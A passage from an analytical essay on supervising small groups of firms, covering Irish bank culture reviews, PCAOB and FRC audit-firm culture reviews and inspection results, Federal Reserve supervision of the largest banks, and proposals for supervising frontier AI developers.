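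The comparison has serious limits. The Dutch comparison group existed mainly in the examiners' memories and in confidential files, so a bank that doubted the comparison couldn't inspect it. The group was also skewed towards firms DNB was already worried about, so a mediocre Irish executive committee might look respectable next to their boards. How openly people contradict their chief executive may also differ between the Netherlands and Ireland for reasons unrelated to banking. The Irish banks don't appear to have objected much on these grounds, but a firm under less pressure might.

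Borrowing assessors also requires another organisation that has already done this kind of work. DNB could help Ireland because it had spent years examining boards in a country with many of them.

### What a reader could work out

Irish law limits what the Central Bank may disclose about individual firms it regulates. The public report therefore describes general patterns, in many places by using "some banks" or "several" instead of a bank's name.

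The report names the five banks, so the findings that applied to all of them were not anonymous. One such finding was that all five have some distance to travel.

Other findings applied to only part of the group. For example, the Central Bank found that "several executive committees display 'firefighting behaviour'". It explained that it was reporting themes common to most of the banks, so "several" should mean three or four of the five. An outsider with no other information can conclude that any particular bank has a 60 or 80 percent chance of having the problem. Each of the five banks can infer more, because it also has a confidential report on itself. If four banks have the problem, the fifth knows that all its rivals do.

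The table shows how this depends on the size of the group, assuming that each bank knows whether the finding applies to it and nobody has any other information. The row for 19 banks corresponds roughly to DNB's finding that about half of its 19 banks had some weakness.

| Banks with the problem | Chance that a given bank has it, to an outsider | Chance that a given rival has it, to a bank with the problem | Chance that a given rival has it, to a bank without the problem |
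|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 19 | 53% | 50% | 56% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A bank can learn almost nothing about its rivals from what it knows about itself when there are 19 banks, a fair amount when there are five, and everything when there are two.

In practice, people have other information about the banks. The report also finds that executives "in some banks" occasionally fall back on a directive style of leadership. The wording alone reveals even less than the first finding, since "some" is vaguer than "several". But the most interested readers are senior Irish bankers, some of whom have probably worked at more than one of the five banks, and they may have a fair idea of which chief executives give orders. The report also links poor collaboration to recent changes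 in the executive team, which anyone can look up in a bank's annual reports.

The review of diversity revealed more because it included numbers. The Central Bank of Ireland wrote that two of the five banks were clearly ahead of the others. There are ten possible pairs, but the Central Bank added that the banks with a clear ambition to improve had announced their goals publicly, so a reader could look up which banks had done so. It also attributed a cluster of applicants aged 65 to 69 for senior posts mainly to one bank. These posts included board seats, and bank directors are public enough figures that a reader might be able to identify the bank.

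Even careful wording can reveal something about individual banks in a group this small. McEvoy said that some banks had put the chief executive in charge of the action plan, others the chief risk officer, and others the head of human resources. Taken literally, these plurals mean at least two banks in each group, or six in total. There were only five, so at least one group must have been a single bank.

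No one has reported much harm from this. The findings were fairly general, and a bank gained little by guessing that its rival was too busy with emergencies. It would be harder for a supervisor to publish something more specific, such as how many managers at each bank were afraid to speak up. The anonymity also meant that a customer choosing a bank could read the whole report and still not know which banks were further ahead.

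### When an average is safe to publish

Suppose the Central Bank had given each bank a score and published only the average. If the average were 62, a bank that knew it had scored 70 could work out that the five scores totalled 310, so the other four totalled 240 and averaged 60. It would know that it was ten points above its rivals' average, but one of them could still have scored 80.

In general, if *n* banks have an average of *A* and a bank's own score is *x*, the others average (*nA* − *x*)/(*n* − 1). With three banks and the same two figures, the other two would average 58. With two banks, the other would have scored 54, and publishing the average would reveal each bank's score to the other. Rounding hides little. If the published 62 was rounded from a value between 61.5 and 62.5, the second bank scored between 53 and 55.

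Banks could also share their scores to work out another bank's. With five banks, four would have to share, which isn't very likely, but with three banks, only two would. Publishing more statistics makes individual scores easier to work out. If a supervisor of three banks publishes an average of 62, a high of 70 and a low of 50, anyone can calculate that the third bank scored 66.

Statistical agencies face this problem whenever they publish totals for an industry with few companies. They commonly require at least three companies to contribute to any published figure, and some require more. If there were only two, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's.

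A minimum number of contributors isn't enough when one or two companies are much larger than the rest, so agencies also use dominance rules, under which they withhold a figure if the largest one or two contributors account for more than a set share of it. A related test measures how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure. If three banks receive 100, 50 and 4 complaints, the published total is 154. The second bank can subtract its own 50 and know that the largest received at most 104, which is within 4 percent of the actual number. An agency that wants a margin of at least 10 percent would withhold the total, even though it has three contributors. Agencies often keep their exact thresholds secret, since knowing them makes it easier to work out the withheld figures.

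American competition authorities used similar rules for a different purpose, to keep competitors from using shared information about prices or wages to collude. In policy statements on health care from the 1990s, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" for surveys that they would not normally challenge. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, none of them could account for more than 25 percent of it, and it had to be impossible to identify any one provider's figures. Companies in other industries also came to treat surveys that met these conditions as safe.

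The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. The department considered them outdated and too permissive about sharing information. The withdrawals did not make surveys of this kind illegal, but the authorities may now challenge one even if it has five contributors.

These rules were written for figures, so they don't settle whether a supervisor may write "several banks". They also concern prices, wages and sales, which rivals can exploit more easily than a culture score. Still, they show roughly how many contributors people with long experience of the problem have required. Three is about the lowest number anyone accepts, and five was once considered safe if the contributors were of similar size.

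### From five banks to three

Ulster Bank announced in 2021 that it would leave the Irish market, and KBC was in talks to sell its loans to Bank of Ireland. The Irish Times' *Banks still not trusted by the public, according to survey* (2022) reported that both were on their way out by July 2022, which left only three of the five banks, AIB, Bank of Ireland and Permanent TSB.

The Irish Banking Culture Board (IBCB) provides the best evidence of what a small and shrinking group can publish. The five banks set it up in 2019 to rebuild public trust. Its member banks fund it, but most of its directors come from outside those banks, and it has no power to demand changes. Since 2018 it has commissioned four surveys of bank staff, and it publishes the results for the sector as a whole.

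IBCB's *Staff Pressures & Strain* reports that 10,648 people at the five banks answered the 2021 survey, and 57 percent were proud to work for their organisation. IBCB's *Proud to work in Banking* (2022) gives the same survey's results without the two departing banks. That left 9,257 replies, and the share who were proud was again 57 percent.

A reader who has both averages can subtract one from the other. If the two counts cover the same kinds of staff, 1,391 of the replies came from Ulster Bank and KBC, and the share of those staff who were proud was also about 57 percent. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 64 percent. With one decimal place, the range would have been less than two points wide, and either bank could then have subtracted its own staff and estimated the other's result. A statistical agency that required three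 contributors would have checked for this before it published the second set. The rounding gave some protection here, and both banks were leaving anyway.

The 2021 survey would have failed the old American test even with five banks. The three remaining banks supplied 87 percent of the replies, so at least one must have supplied about 29 percent or more, above the test's limit of 25 percent.

The 2023 survey covered only three banks. IBCB's *2023 éist Staff Culture Survey* (2023) reports on 10,073 replies and breaks them down by division, seniority and length of service, but not by bank ("éist" is Irish for "listen"). It also compares the Irish results with a benchmark from other financial firms around the world, owned by Ipsos Karian and Box, which ran the survey. Using an outside benchmark is another way to get a peer group, and it showed differences that comparing the three Irish banks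 might have missed. Only 39 percent of staff said that people where they worked tried new ways of doing things even if it meant getting it wrong, 19 points below the benchmark. The Irish banks scored 65 percent on whether staff felt able to speak up about behaviour they thought wrong, 15 points below the benchmark, but were four points above it on doing business ethically.

As with the Dutch examiners' experience, readers can't see which firms are in the benchmark. IBCB describes them only as a group of leading banking and financial institutions. Staff in different countries may also use the word "agree" differently. But the benchmark is a number, so a bank can see how far behind it is, and the company can update the benchmark as it surveys more firms.

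Small groups of people need protection as well as small groups of banks, but IBCB wasn't entirely consistent about protecting them. It didn't publish how many of the 11 employees who had reported sexual harassment felt listened to, apparently because the group was so small. But it did publish a diversity score for the ten people who described their gender in their own words.

IBCB's *éist Staff Culture Survey* (2026) reports a slight decline. The share of staff who thought their bank did business ethically was 83 percent, down from 86 in 2023. Almost seven in ten saw no conflict between their bank's stated values and its practice, down from 76 percent. IBCB also found that staff felt less safe speaking up, and noted that this is common during major organisational change. IBCB may be right, but the sector's average isn't enough to confirm it. A seven-point fall could mean that all three banks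 fell by seven points or, if they were of equal size, that one fell by 21 and the other two didn't change. These cases would call for very different responses, and the public can't tell which one occurred.

If the Central Bank repeated its review with three banks, it could do most of the work as before. It could still send each bank a detailed private report and require an action plan. The public report would be much harder to write, because vague words become precise in a group of three. "Most banks" would mean exactly two, and the third bank would know which two. "Some banks" would mean one or two. Publishing a finding that held for all three would be safe only in that it would surprise none of them.

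The Central Bank could pool staff from all three banks and report on differences between groups such as branch employees and senior managers, as IBCB does. It would have to check that the result didn't come mainly from one large bank. It could also add smaller lenders, but then it would be comparing big retail banks with firms that do different work. Or the government could change the law to let the Central Bank name the banks, as Britain's audit regulator names the largest audit firms in some of its findings.

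Supervisors can also rely less on comparison. The 2018 report recommended conduct standards for individual bankers and a rule that senior executives must set out in writing who is responsible for what. In 2023, Ireland passed a law providing for both. A supervisor can hold an executive to standards like these however many banks the country has, but the standards cover only the part of a bank's culture that someone can put in writing.

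## Culture reviews of the largest audit firms

Six accounting firms audit most of America's large public companies, checking their accounts on behalf of investors: the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and the smaller BDO and Grant Thornton. Regulators in the United States and Britain have each reviewed the culture of a handful of these firms and, like the Central Bank of Ireland, mostly left firms' names out of the findings. But both also publish audit inspection results under each firm's name. We can therefore use audit to see what naming adds, and whether readers can tell from the named results which firms the unnamed findings describe.

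### The American review

The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), began its review in September 2023. Its inspectors had been finding more faulty audits since 2020, and it wanted to know whether the firms' cultures had contributed. Its main measure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence.

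For *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024), PCAOB staff interviewed 156 people at the six firms: 15 leaders of audit practices and 141 engagement partners, who run individual audits. That is about 26 interviews per firm, only two or three of them with leaders. The staff also read internal messages, employee survey results and organisation charts, and drew on their inspections of each firm's quality controls, the policies by which a firm trains, supervises, pays and checks its auditors. They interviewed no junior auditors, so what the PCAOB reports about them comes largely from their bosses.

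Asking partners directly whether their firm had a problem revealed little. About 98 percent said its culture promoted professional scepticism, a questioning attitude towards the client's evidence, and about 99 percent said its structure did not hinder audit quality. Either the rise in faulty audits had little to do with scepticism or structure, or partners don't report such problems to their regulator.

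The staff learned more by comparing leaders with partners, much as APRA did by comparing executives with other employees in its bank survey. At one firm, leaders saw no shortage of the right people, but about 41 percent of the partners (probably nine or ten people) worried about competence or staffing. At another, interviewees described tension between the firm's original offices and those it had acquired, which no leader mentioned. When the staff asked what mattered most in the firm's culture, audit quality was the most common answer, but a significant share of the partners named growth, profit or something else. Leaders at four firms said audit quality counted most towards a partner's pay, while leaders at the other two said the partner's portfolio of clients did.

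At five of the six firms, a minority of interviewees blamed the rise in faulty audits on tougher inspections. The PCAOB replied that it had always inspected against its own standards and still did. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because inspectors can apply the same standards more strictly.

### What six firms can show about centralisation

The review's most practical suggestion is that centralised firms may deliver better audits. Two firms had adopted central structures and standard procedures several years earlier, with national experts whom any audit team could consult. The other four were still moving in that direction. The staff observed that the more centralised firms appeared to have fewer deficient audits. The PCAOB (2024) repeated this in its announcement, but said only that centralisation and standardisation "may be correlated with audit quality."

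The suggestion therefore rests on comparing two firms with four others. Suppose the two centralised firms had the lowest deficiency rates of the six. Six firms form 15 possible pairs, so a characteristic shared by two firms but unrelated to audit quality would still match the best pair one time in 15 (6.7 percent). Even a perfect pattern would therefore miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The staff also looked at many characteristics. With ten unrelated ones, each shared by two firms, there would be about an even chance that at least one matched the best pair.

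The firms also differ in size, in the clients they audit and in how much they have grown by acquisition. The PCAOB also found that deficiency rates were lowest at the firms where the most interviewees had started their careers and highest at the firms where the fewest had. If the same firms centralised early and promoted from within, nobody can tell from their results which of the two helped. Comparing only the Big Four would remove much of the difference in size, but four firms form only six pairs, so the chance of a coincidence rises to one in six. The cause could also run the other way, because a firm whose offices already work alike will find it easier to centralise.

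Six cases are better for learning how centralisation might work. At one centralised firm, auditors could consult experts without charging the time to a client, which interviewees said had removed the stigma of asking questions. At a less centralised firm, teams had been free to document their work as they liked, and interviewees thought the resulting inconsistency might explain some of the firm's faulty audits. A leader there believed two rivals had coped better with the pandemic because their standard procedures let them use staff from any region. These accounts are more persuasive than the correlation, although people at a firm that is spending heavily on centralisation have a reason to believe it works.

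A better test would use a single firm whose offices adopt standard templates at different times. The PCAOB could compare each office's inspection results before and after adoption. It inspects about 60 audits a year at each of the Big Four, so a usable answer might take several years, but the test wouldn't require more firms.

### The British review

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reviewed eight firms five years before the Americans started. Its *Audit Culture Thematic Review* (2018) covers the British firms in the same six networks, plus Mazars and RSM. The FRC sent each firm 35 questions and received 239 pages of answers with 605 attachments. It held 32 meetings with the firms' senior leaders and eight with their independent non-executives, outsiders who help oversee each firm. It also surveyed partners and staff, receiving 300 replies (a 50 percent response rate). It paid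 the Institute of Business Ethics £19,000 to run 24 focus groups with 228 participants. Finally, it spoke to investors and the chairs of companies' audit committees, the board members who deal with the auditor.

Unlike the American review, this one included the views of junior staff. In the survey, 94 percent of respondents knew how their firm expected them to behave, but only 77 percent felt able to speak out when colleagues behaved otherwise. In the focus groups, auditors cared about quality mainly because mistakes would damage their firm's reputation. Participants at only one firm had a clear sense that audits exist to give people confidence in the capital markets.

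The FRC reported how many firms did something rather than ranking them. For example, it wrote that "four of the eight" gave better audits a prominent place in their overall strategy, and that three had no clear assessment of quality when promoting staff below partner. It said it had no single culture in mind and that differences between firms could be a healthy form of competition. A ranking would also have been unreliable, because the survey averaged fewer than 40 replies per firm.

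The review named individual firms almost entirely for good practice. It named EY for an award scheme that recognises staff who live up to the firm's values, and Mazars for a committee on which elected employees advise its executives. Praise can still reveal a weakness, as when the FRC commended BDO for responding quickly after discovering that its junior staff saw a lack of accountability for quality. The review also lists seven firms' statements of purpose without naming the firms, but one is identifiable because it is EY's slogan, "Building a better working world".

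This approach made it easy for the firms to share good ideas, but gave the users of audits little they could act on. They could read that three firms had a weakness in promotions, but not which firms they were. Investors told the FRC that they would give culture more weight when choosing an auditor if they could see more of it.

Both reviews found that firms punish poor work more reliably than they reward good work. Because this weakness is common to the industry, ranking the firms would not have revealed it.

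### Results under the firms' own names

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, requires it to publish its inspection reports. They name the audit firm but not the companies whose audits were faulty. For 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four, 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates by year of inspection:

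| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the deficiency rates don't describe all of a firm's work. They do measure how often a firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. That standard is fixed, so a rate of 86 percent is bad even without five other firms for comparison.

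Criticisms of a firm's quality controls, which are closer to culture, stay private under section 104(g)(2) of the Act if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two earlier reports for this reason. The threat of publication gives a firm a strong incentive to fix the problem, and it would work just as well if the firm had no rivals. But the public never learns about the problems that firms fix, and has to trust the board's judgment of what counts as fixed.

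The FRC now names firms in more of its findings than it did in 2018. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that at least 89 percent of the audits inspected at each of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC needed no more than limited improvements, for the second year running. At BDO, the figure was 50 percent. The FRC also lists the areas where it found faults in each large firm's quality management, and reports that EY had to correct severe deficiencies in its whistleblowing procedures. American law would keep such quality management findings private at first. Detailed action plans still go to the firms privately. The report plots the six largest firms' results on a single chart, although the FRC writes that it "is not intended for the direct comparison of firms".

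Firms care about the named results. KPMG's American firm had been doing badly in inspections, and between 2015 and 2017 people there obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through staff the firm had hired from the regulator. They used the lists to improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

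### Tracing the unnamed findings

Results published by firm name make it much easier to guess which firms parts of the American culture review describe. The PCAOB wrote that the firms with the fewest home-grown partners had the highest deficiency rates over three years. In 2023, the rates were 86 percent at BDO and 54 percent at Grant Thornton, well above the rest. The firms with the most home-grown partners should have rates near the low end, and PwC and Deloitte had the lowest. These two firms are also the obvious guess for the ones that centralised early.

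These are guesses, because one year's ranking may differ from the three-year ranking that the PCAOB used. BDO is a fairly safe guess. Deloitte is a less certain one, because a few different audits could have reversed the order of Deloitte and KPMG. In 2023, inspectors found deficiencies in 12 of Deloitte's 56 audits and 15 of KPMG's 58.

Other details help narrow down which firm is being described, even without inspection results. Interviewees at one firm said that most of its revenue came from clients that were not public companies, and that partners had to be persuaded to take on public ones. That sounds like BDO or Grant Thornton. Another firm began restructuring its audit practice on a national model in 2023, which its competitors and former employees would surely recognise. But about 15 percent of interviewees at one firm wanted staffing to take more account of industry expertise, and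 a reader has no obvious way to find out which firm that was.

As with the five Irish banks, each firm can also use what it knows about itself to narrow down which of the others is which. The PCAOB added to the problem by linking an unnamed characteristic to a published number, which readers could use to identify firms. It could have left the link out, but it had set out to learn whether culture is connected to faulty audits.

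### Whether the 2025 results are too good

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved that much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. He puts the odds of the overall fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and of EY's fall from 28 to 5 percent at 1 in 6,000. EY had the largest fall of the four, so using it as the example somewhat overstates the case against chance, but chance is still a poor explanation. The calculation can't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

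Kramer suspects the regulators. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer thinks the gaps may mean that PwC and EY had challenged findings, although he concedes that he is speculating about a secret process.

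The SEC sometimes takes up such requests. The PCAOB (2026) updated a different inspection report after an SEC determination, which could have been for or against the firm. But the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted version during an SEC review, and Kramer notes that none appeared for the Big Four, so he considers intervention by the board more likely.

The regulator's case rests partly on timing. In September 2025, months before Logothetis took over, acting chair George Botic said preliminary results already showed lower deficiency rates for the six firms combined (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). That makes it hard to credit the whole decline to the new board. But his statement doesn't show how large the decline was before the firms saw their draft reports. Kramer accepts that some improvement was plausible.

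The PCAOB (2026) posted the six reports in August without commenting on the improvement, which Kramer found strange. In October its staff reported better audits in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). BDO and Grant Thornton also improved considerably, which counts against the idea that the PCAOB favoured only the Big Four, but would fit either real progress or more lenient inspections of all firms. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit industry, points out that the reports identified only one restatement, a correction of accounts a company had already published. This is mildly reassuring at best, because errors can take years to surface.

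British inspections offer a rough outside check. The Big Four's British firms also score well, but their results were largely steady between the last two cycles. They are separate partnerships graded under a different system, so this doesn't settle the question about the American firms either. The public may never see the evidence that would settle it, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps the inspection process confidential. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for the draft findings, which the firms are free to share.

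Under Logothetis, the PCAOB (2026) is developing inspections that rely more on firms' quality controls and reconsidering how it reports results. He told an interviewer that findings change behaviour only if firms take them seriously, and that he had heard that audit committees "have tuned out the PCAOB", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem*. Doubts about the 2025 results won't help the PCAOB's credibility, and they also make those results a poor test of the culture review. If the review was right, firms that were still centralising in 2023 should have caught up with those that centralised early. EY did catch up with Deloitte in 2025, but if the inspections also changed, that is weak evidence about either firm.

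### Firms too few to shut down

Firms listen to a regulator partly because it can punish them, but the most severe sanction, putting a firm out of business, becomes harder to threaten as the number of firms falls. If one of 30 equal firms closes, each of the others has to take on about 3 percent more work, compared with a third more if one of four closes. A large company may also not be able to choose freely among the remaining firms, because independence rules prevent it from hiring an auditor that also sells it certain consulting services.

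There were five big audit firms until 2002. That March, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of Arthur Andersen for obstructing justice, after the firm's staff destroyed documents about its audits of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001. Clients began to leave before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In May 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions.

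Three months later, prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy. The firm had admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, which the government said had cost it at least $2.5 billion in taxes. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if KPMG paid $456 million, restricted its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. They dropped the charge in early 2007.

There is good evidence that Andersen's fate influenced this decision. Announcing the deal, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent employees and even affect the national economy. A conviction was especially dangerous for an audit firm because SEC rules suspend anyone convicted of a felony from practising before the agency, which would stop the firm from auditing public companies.

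But KPMG might have received similar terms even in an industry with 30 large firms. It had admitted wrongdoing, cooperated and replaced some of the people responsible, and Justice Department guidelines told prosecutors to consider all of these. Prosecutors made many such deals with companies that would have been easy to replace. The fear that other companies would collapse as Andersen had may also have been exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no public company convicted between 2001 and 2010 that had failed because of the conviction. This is less reassuring about KPMG, because audit firms are more vulnerable than most companies. Since KPMG was both cooperative and hard to replace, we can't tell from its case which mattered more, though Gonzales's words suggest that being hard to replace mattered a good deal.

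Other governments have taken the risk. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, PwC's affiliate and one of the country's four largest audit firms, from most of its audit work for two months because its accountants had helped a client falsify financial statements. The firm lost many clients and dissolved the following year. In 2024 China suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande. Both countries still had the other large networks.

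A regulator can also choose a penalty that hurts the firm but doesn't leave its clients without an auditor. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator penalized EY over its work for the collapsed payments company Wirecard. It barred EY from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years, but existing clients could keep EY as their auditor.

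## The Federal Reserve and the eight largest US banks

The audit regulators inspect a sample of each firm's work each year. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a standing team to monitor each of the largest US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) all year. Two advocates of supervising frontier AI developers draw on this model, and one of them sees the small number of developers as a reason to use it.

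The Federal Reserve's *Global Systemically Important Banks* (2026) lists eight companies: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. The group had 16 members in February 2016, including four foreign banks and four companies that were mainly insurers or lenders rather than banks. According to LexBlog, the Federal Reserve limited the group from 2021 to the American banks whose failure would do the most damage. Even these eight differ considerably. Two mostly hold and administer other investors' securities, two developed as investment banks, and four are large commercial banks.

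### A team for each bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised the 12 group members in its district. In 2014, each firm's team had the equivalent of eight to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. An average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity, also worked on each firm, bringing the average total to about 21 people.

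The head of the team dealt with the firm's chief executive and board. Financial analysts dealt with its chief financial officer, and other members followed its main businesses or its internal operations. The team received the firm's own management reports, some daily, and met its managers regularly. Team members asked open questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They also put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. A supervisor can compare answers this way at a single firm, much as APRA compared executives' answers with their staff's.

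Staff spent most of their time on routine monitoring and other everyday work, and about 16 percent of their hours on horizontal programmes. But Eisenbach and colleagues also write that about half of the teams' work involved several firms, so the line between the two kinds of work must have been blurred.

The teams had strong legal powers and used the strongest of them sparingly. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the 12 firms received about 1,340 "matters requiring attention", which are confidential written demands to fix a problem within a reasonable time, and 160 that were more urgent. The firms faced only about 20 formal actions, which the Federal Reserve usually publishes. A firm that ignored a confidential demand risked fines or limits on its growth, dividends and mergers. The threat of these penalties doesn't depend on having other firms to compare, but it didn't work quickly.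 About half of the 1,340 demands were still open at the end of the period.

Most of this work concerned capital, liquidity, risk management and governance. It touched on culture mainly through governance, for example when examiners asked how a board had reached a decision. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, found in its *Thematic Review on Supervisory Frameworks and Approaches for SIBs* (2015) that supervisors of the largest banks still had difficulty assessing risk culture.

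### One horizontal review from start to finish

The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle* sets out the steps of a horizontal review ("LISCC" is the programme's former name). Such a review might examine how banks control changes to their computer systems.

1. **Choosing the topic and the banks.** Supervisors from across the programme share what they have seen during the year and propose topics. A committee of senior officials approves one plan for all the banks. A review may cover the whole group or only some of it, and two banks are enough.
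2. **Setting the questions.** Supervisors write a memo that explains the reasons for the review and lists its objectives, procedures and questions. Once senior colleagues have approved it, each bank gets a letter describing the review and requesting documents.
3. **Examining the banks.** Examiners interview managers, read the documents and test individual transactions. Either one team visits every bank or each bank's own team works from the same memo.
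4. **Comparing the results.** The examiners combine their evaluations into a summary that records any disagreements. They then present their proposed findings to experienced supervisors from elsewhere in the programme, who often compare similar problems at several banks before deciding how serious each one is.
5. **Telling the bank.** The examiners present the results to the bank's managers at a formal meeting, and a letter to its management or board sets out what it must fix.
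6. **Checking the repair.** When the bank's internal auditors consider the problem fixed, examiners test whether the repair works. If it doesn't, the finding stays open and the bank has to submit a new plan.

In the third step, a single team covering all the banks is more likely to judge them by the same standard, but a team dedicated to one bank knows better where to look. The fourth step partly corrects for the dedicated team's weakness, because people who don't deal with the bank every day can challenge the team's conclusions.

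In this process, supervisors use peer comparison mainly before they give the bank any feedback, to help them decide whether a weakness is unusual. The bank then receives findings about itself and, at the end of the year, a rating. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that the ratings in use at the time were absolute, so all the banks could do well, or all could do badly, in the same year. Senior officials still reviewed all the ratings together to keep them consistent.

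Comparing banks was difficult even with these resources. The Financial Stability Board reported that supervisors struggled to get comparable data for horizontal reviews because banks had no common definitions for much of what the reviews covered. Some supervisors also found it hard to fit the results into their ongoing supervision of each bank. AI developers have even fewer shared definitions. If one company counts every blocked action by a model as a safety incident and another counts only those that caused harm, their incident totals can't be compared.

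### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve issued new operating principles for its supervisors in October 2025 and revised them the following spring. Under the *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), supervisors of the eight banks and other large banks should no longer carry out horizontal reviews unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. They must measure each bank against supervisory expectations, not against the best practice among its peers. They must also share the results of a horizontal review, including comparisons between the banks, in confidence with the banks they reviewed.

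The Federal Reserve's June 2026 *Supervisory Developments* describes a move from large annual reviews towards smaller ones. Supervisors now do most of their priority work on large banks by examining firms individually. For the 33 large banks outside the top eight, they group firms by size, complexity, business model and risk, and may leave some out. Supervisors may still point out best practices, but they won't criticise a bank for not adopting them.

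The Federal Reserve has also reviewed its outstanding demands on banks. Supervisors close or downgrade those that don't fit the new principles, which put more weight on material financial risks. At the end of 2025, the eight largest banks had 121 outstanding demands, an average of about 15 each. Some internal manuals still describe the older system, and staff are rewriting them.

The move towards fixed standards has some merit, since a bank that manages a risk adequately shouldn't have to copy a rival that does more. But fixed standards suit capital better than culture, because supervisors have few written standards for culture and have relied on comparing banks instead. Culture reviews may also be hard to justify under the new cost test, because their benefits are harder to count than their costs.

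Giving banks the comparisons should make the remaining reviews more persuasive, for the reasons supervisors gave Starling Insights. But it makes anonymity harder to keep when a review covers only a few banks, as in Ireland.

### The case for supervising a small group

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision by two powers. Supervisors can gather private information, such as by reading internal documents, interviewing staff and observing meetings. They also have discretion over how to act on it, from giving informal advice to delaying a product. He thinks this suits frontier AI because the technology changes faster than legislators can write rules, companies know more about it than governments do, and the most serious risks are still speculative. Supervisors could build expertise now and intervene more forcefully later if they found good reason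 to.

Under his proposal, a law would bar companies from activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, require changes to a model and, in extreme cases, revoke a company's licence.

In the longer article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, supervision could work, and the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. None of these conditions concerns the number of companies.

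Michael Bennett, who builds on Wills's work, favours supervision that is continuous, with information arriving all the time, and dedicated, with staff assigned to particular companies. He argues that continuous supervision matters for AI because serious risks may arise while a company is using a new model internally, before any release that would prompt an inspection. But this supervision is expensive, and governments can afford it only when accidents would do great damage and there are few companies to watch. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier and concludes that AI meets both conditions. If many more companies caught up, he would consider supervising some of them less closely.

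The New York staffing figures support his point about cost. At 21 people per firm, supervising three developers would take 63 people, and all five American companies on the wider count would take 105. Giving the same attention to each of the 3,316 small banking organisations the Federal Reserve oversees would take about 70,000. OpenAI and Anthropic also have far fewer employees than JPMorgan Chase, so a team of 21 could get to know a larger part of each company.

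The saving is somewhat smaller than this suggests. The New York Fed's risk departments had the equivalent of 262 staff in 2014, and less than half of their work was for the 12 largest firms. The departments could spread the cost of an expert in a narrow subject over many banks. An AI supervisor would also need experts in several narrow subjects, but could spread their cost over only a few companies. It would also have to compete with those companies to hire them, and the companies pay much more than governments do.

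Bennett's argument about what a supervisor can afford doesn't settle what it can learn. A team of 21 may discover that a developer's safety staff rarely win arguments with its product managers. With only two other developers for comparison, the team would have to judge this practice by its consequences, as the Irish reviewers did.

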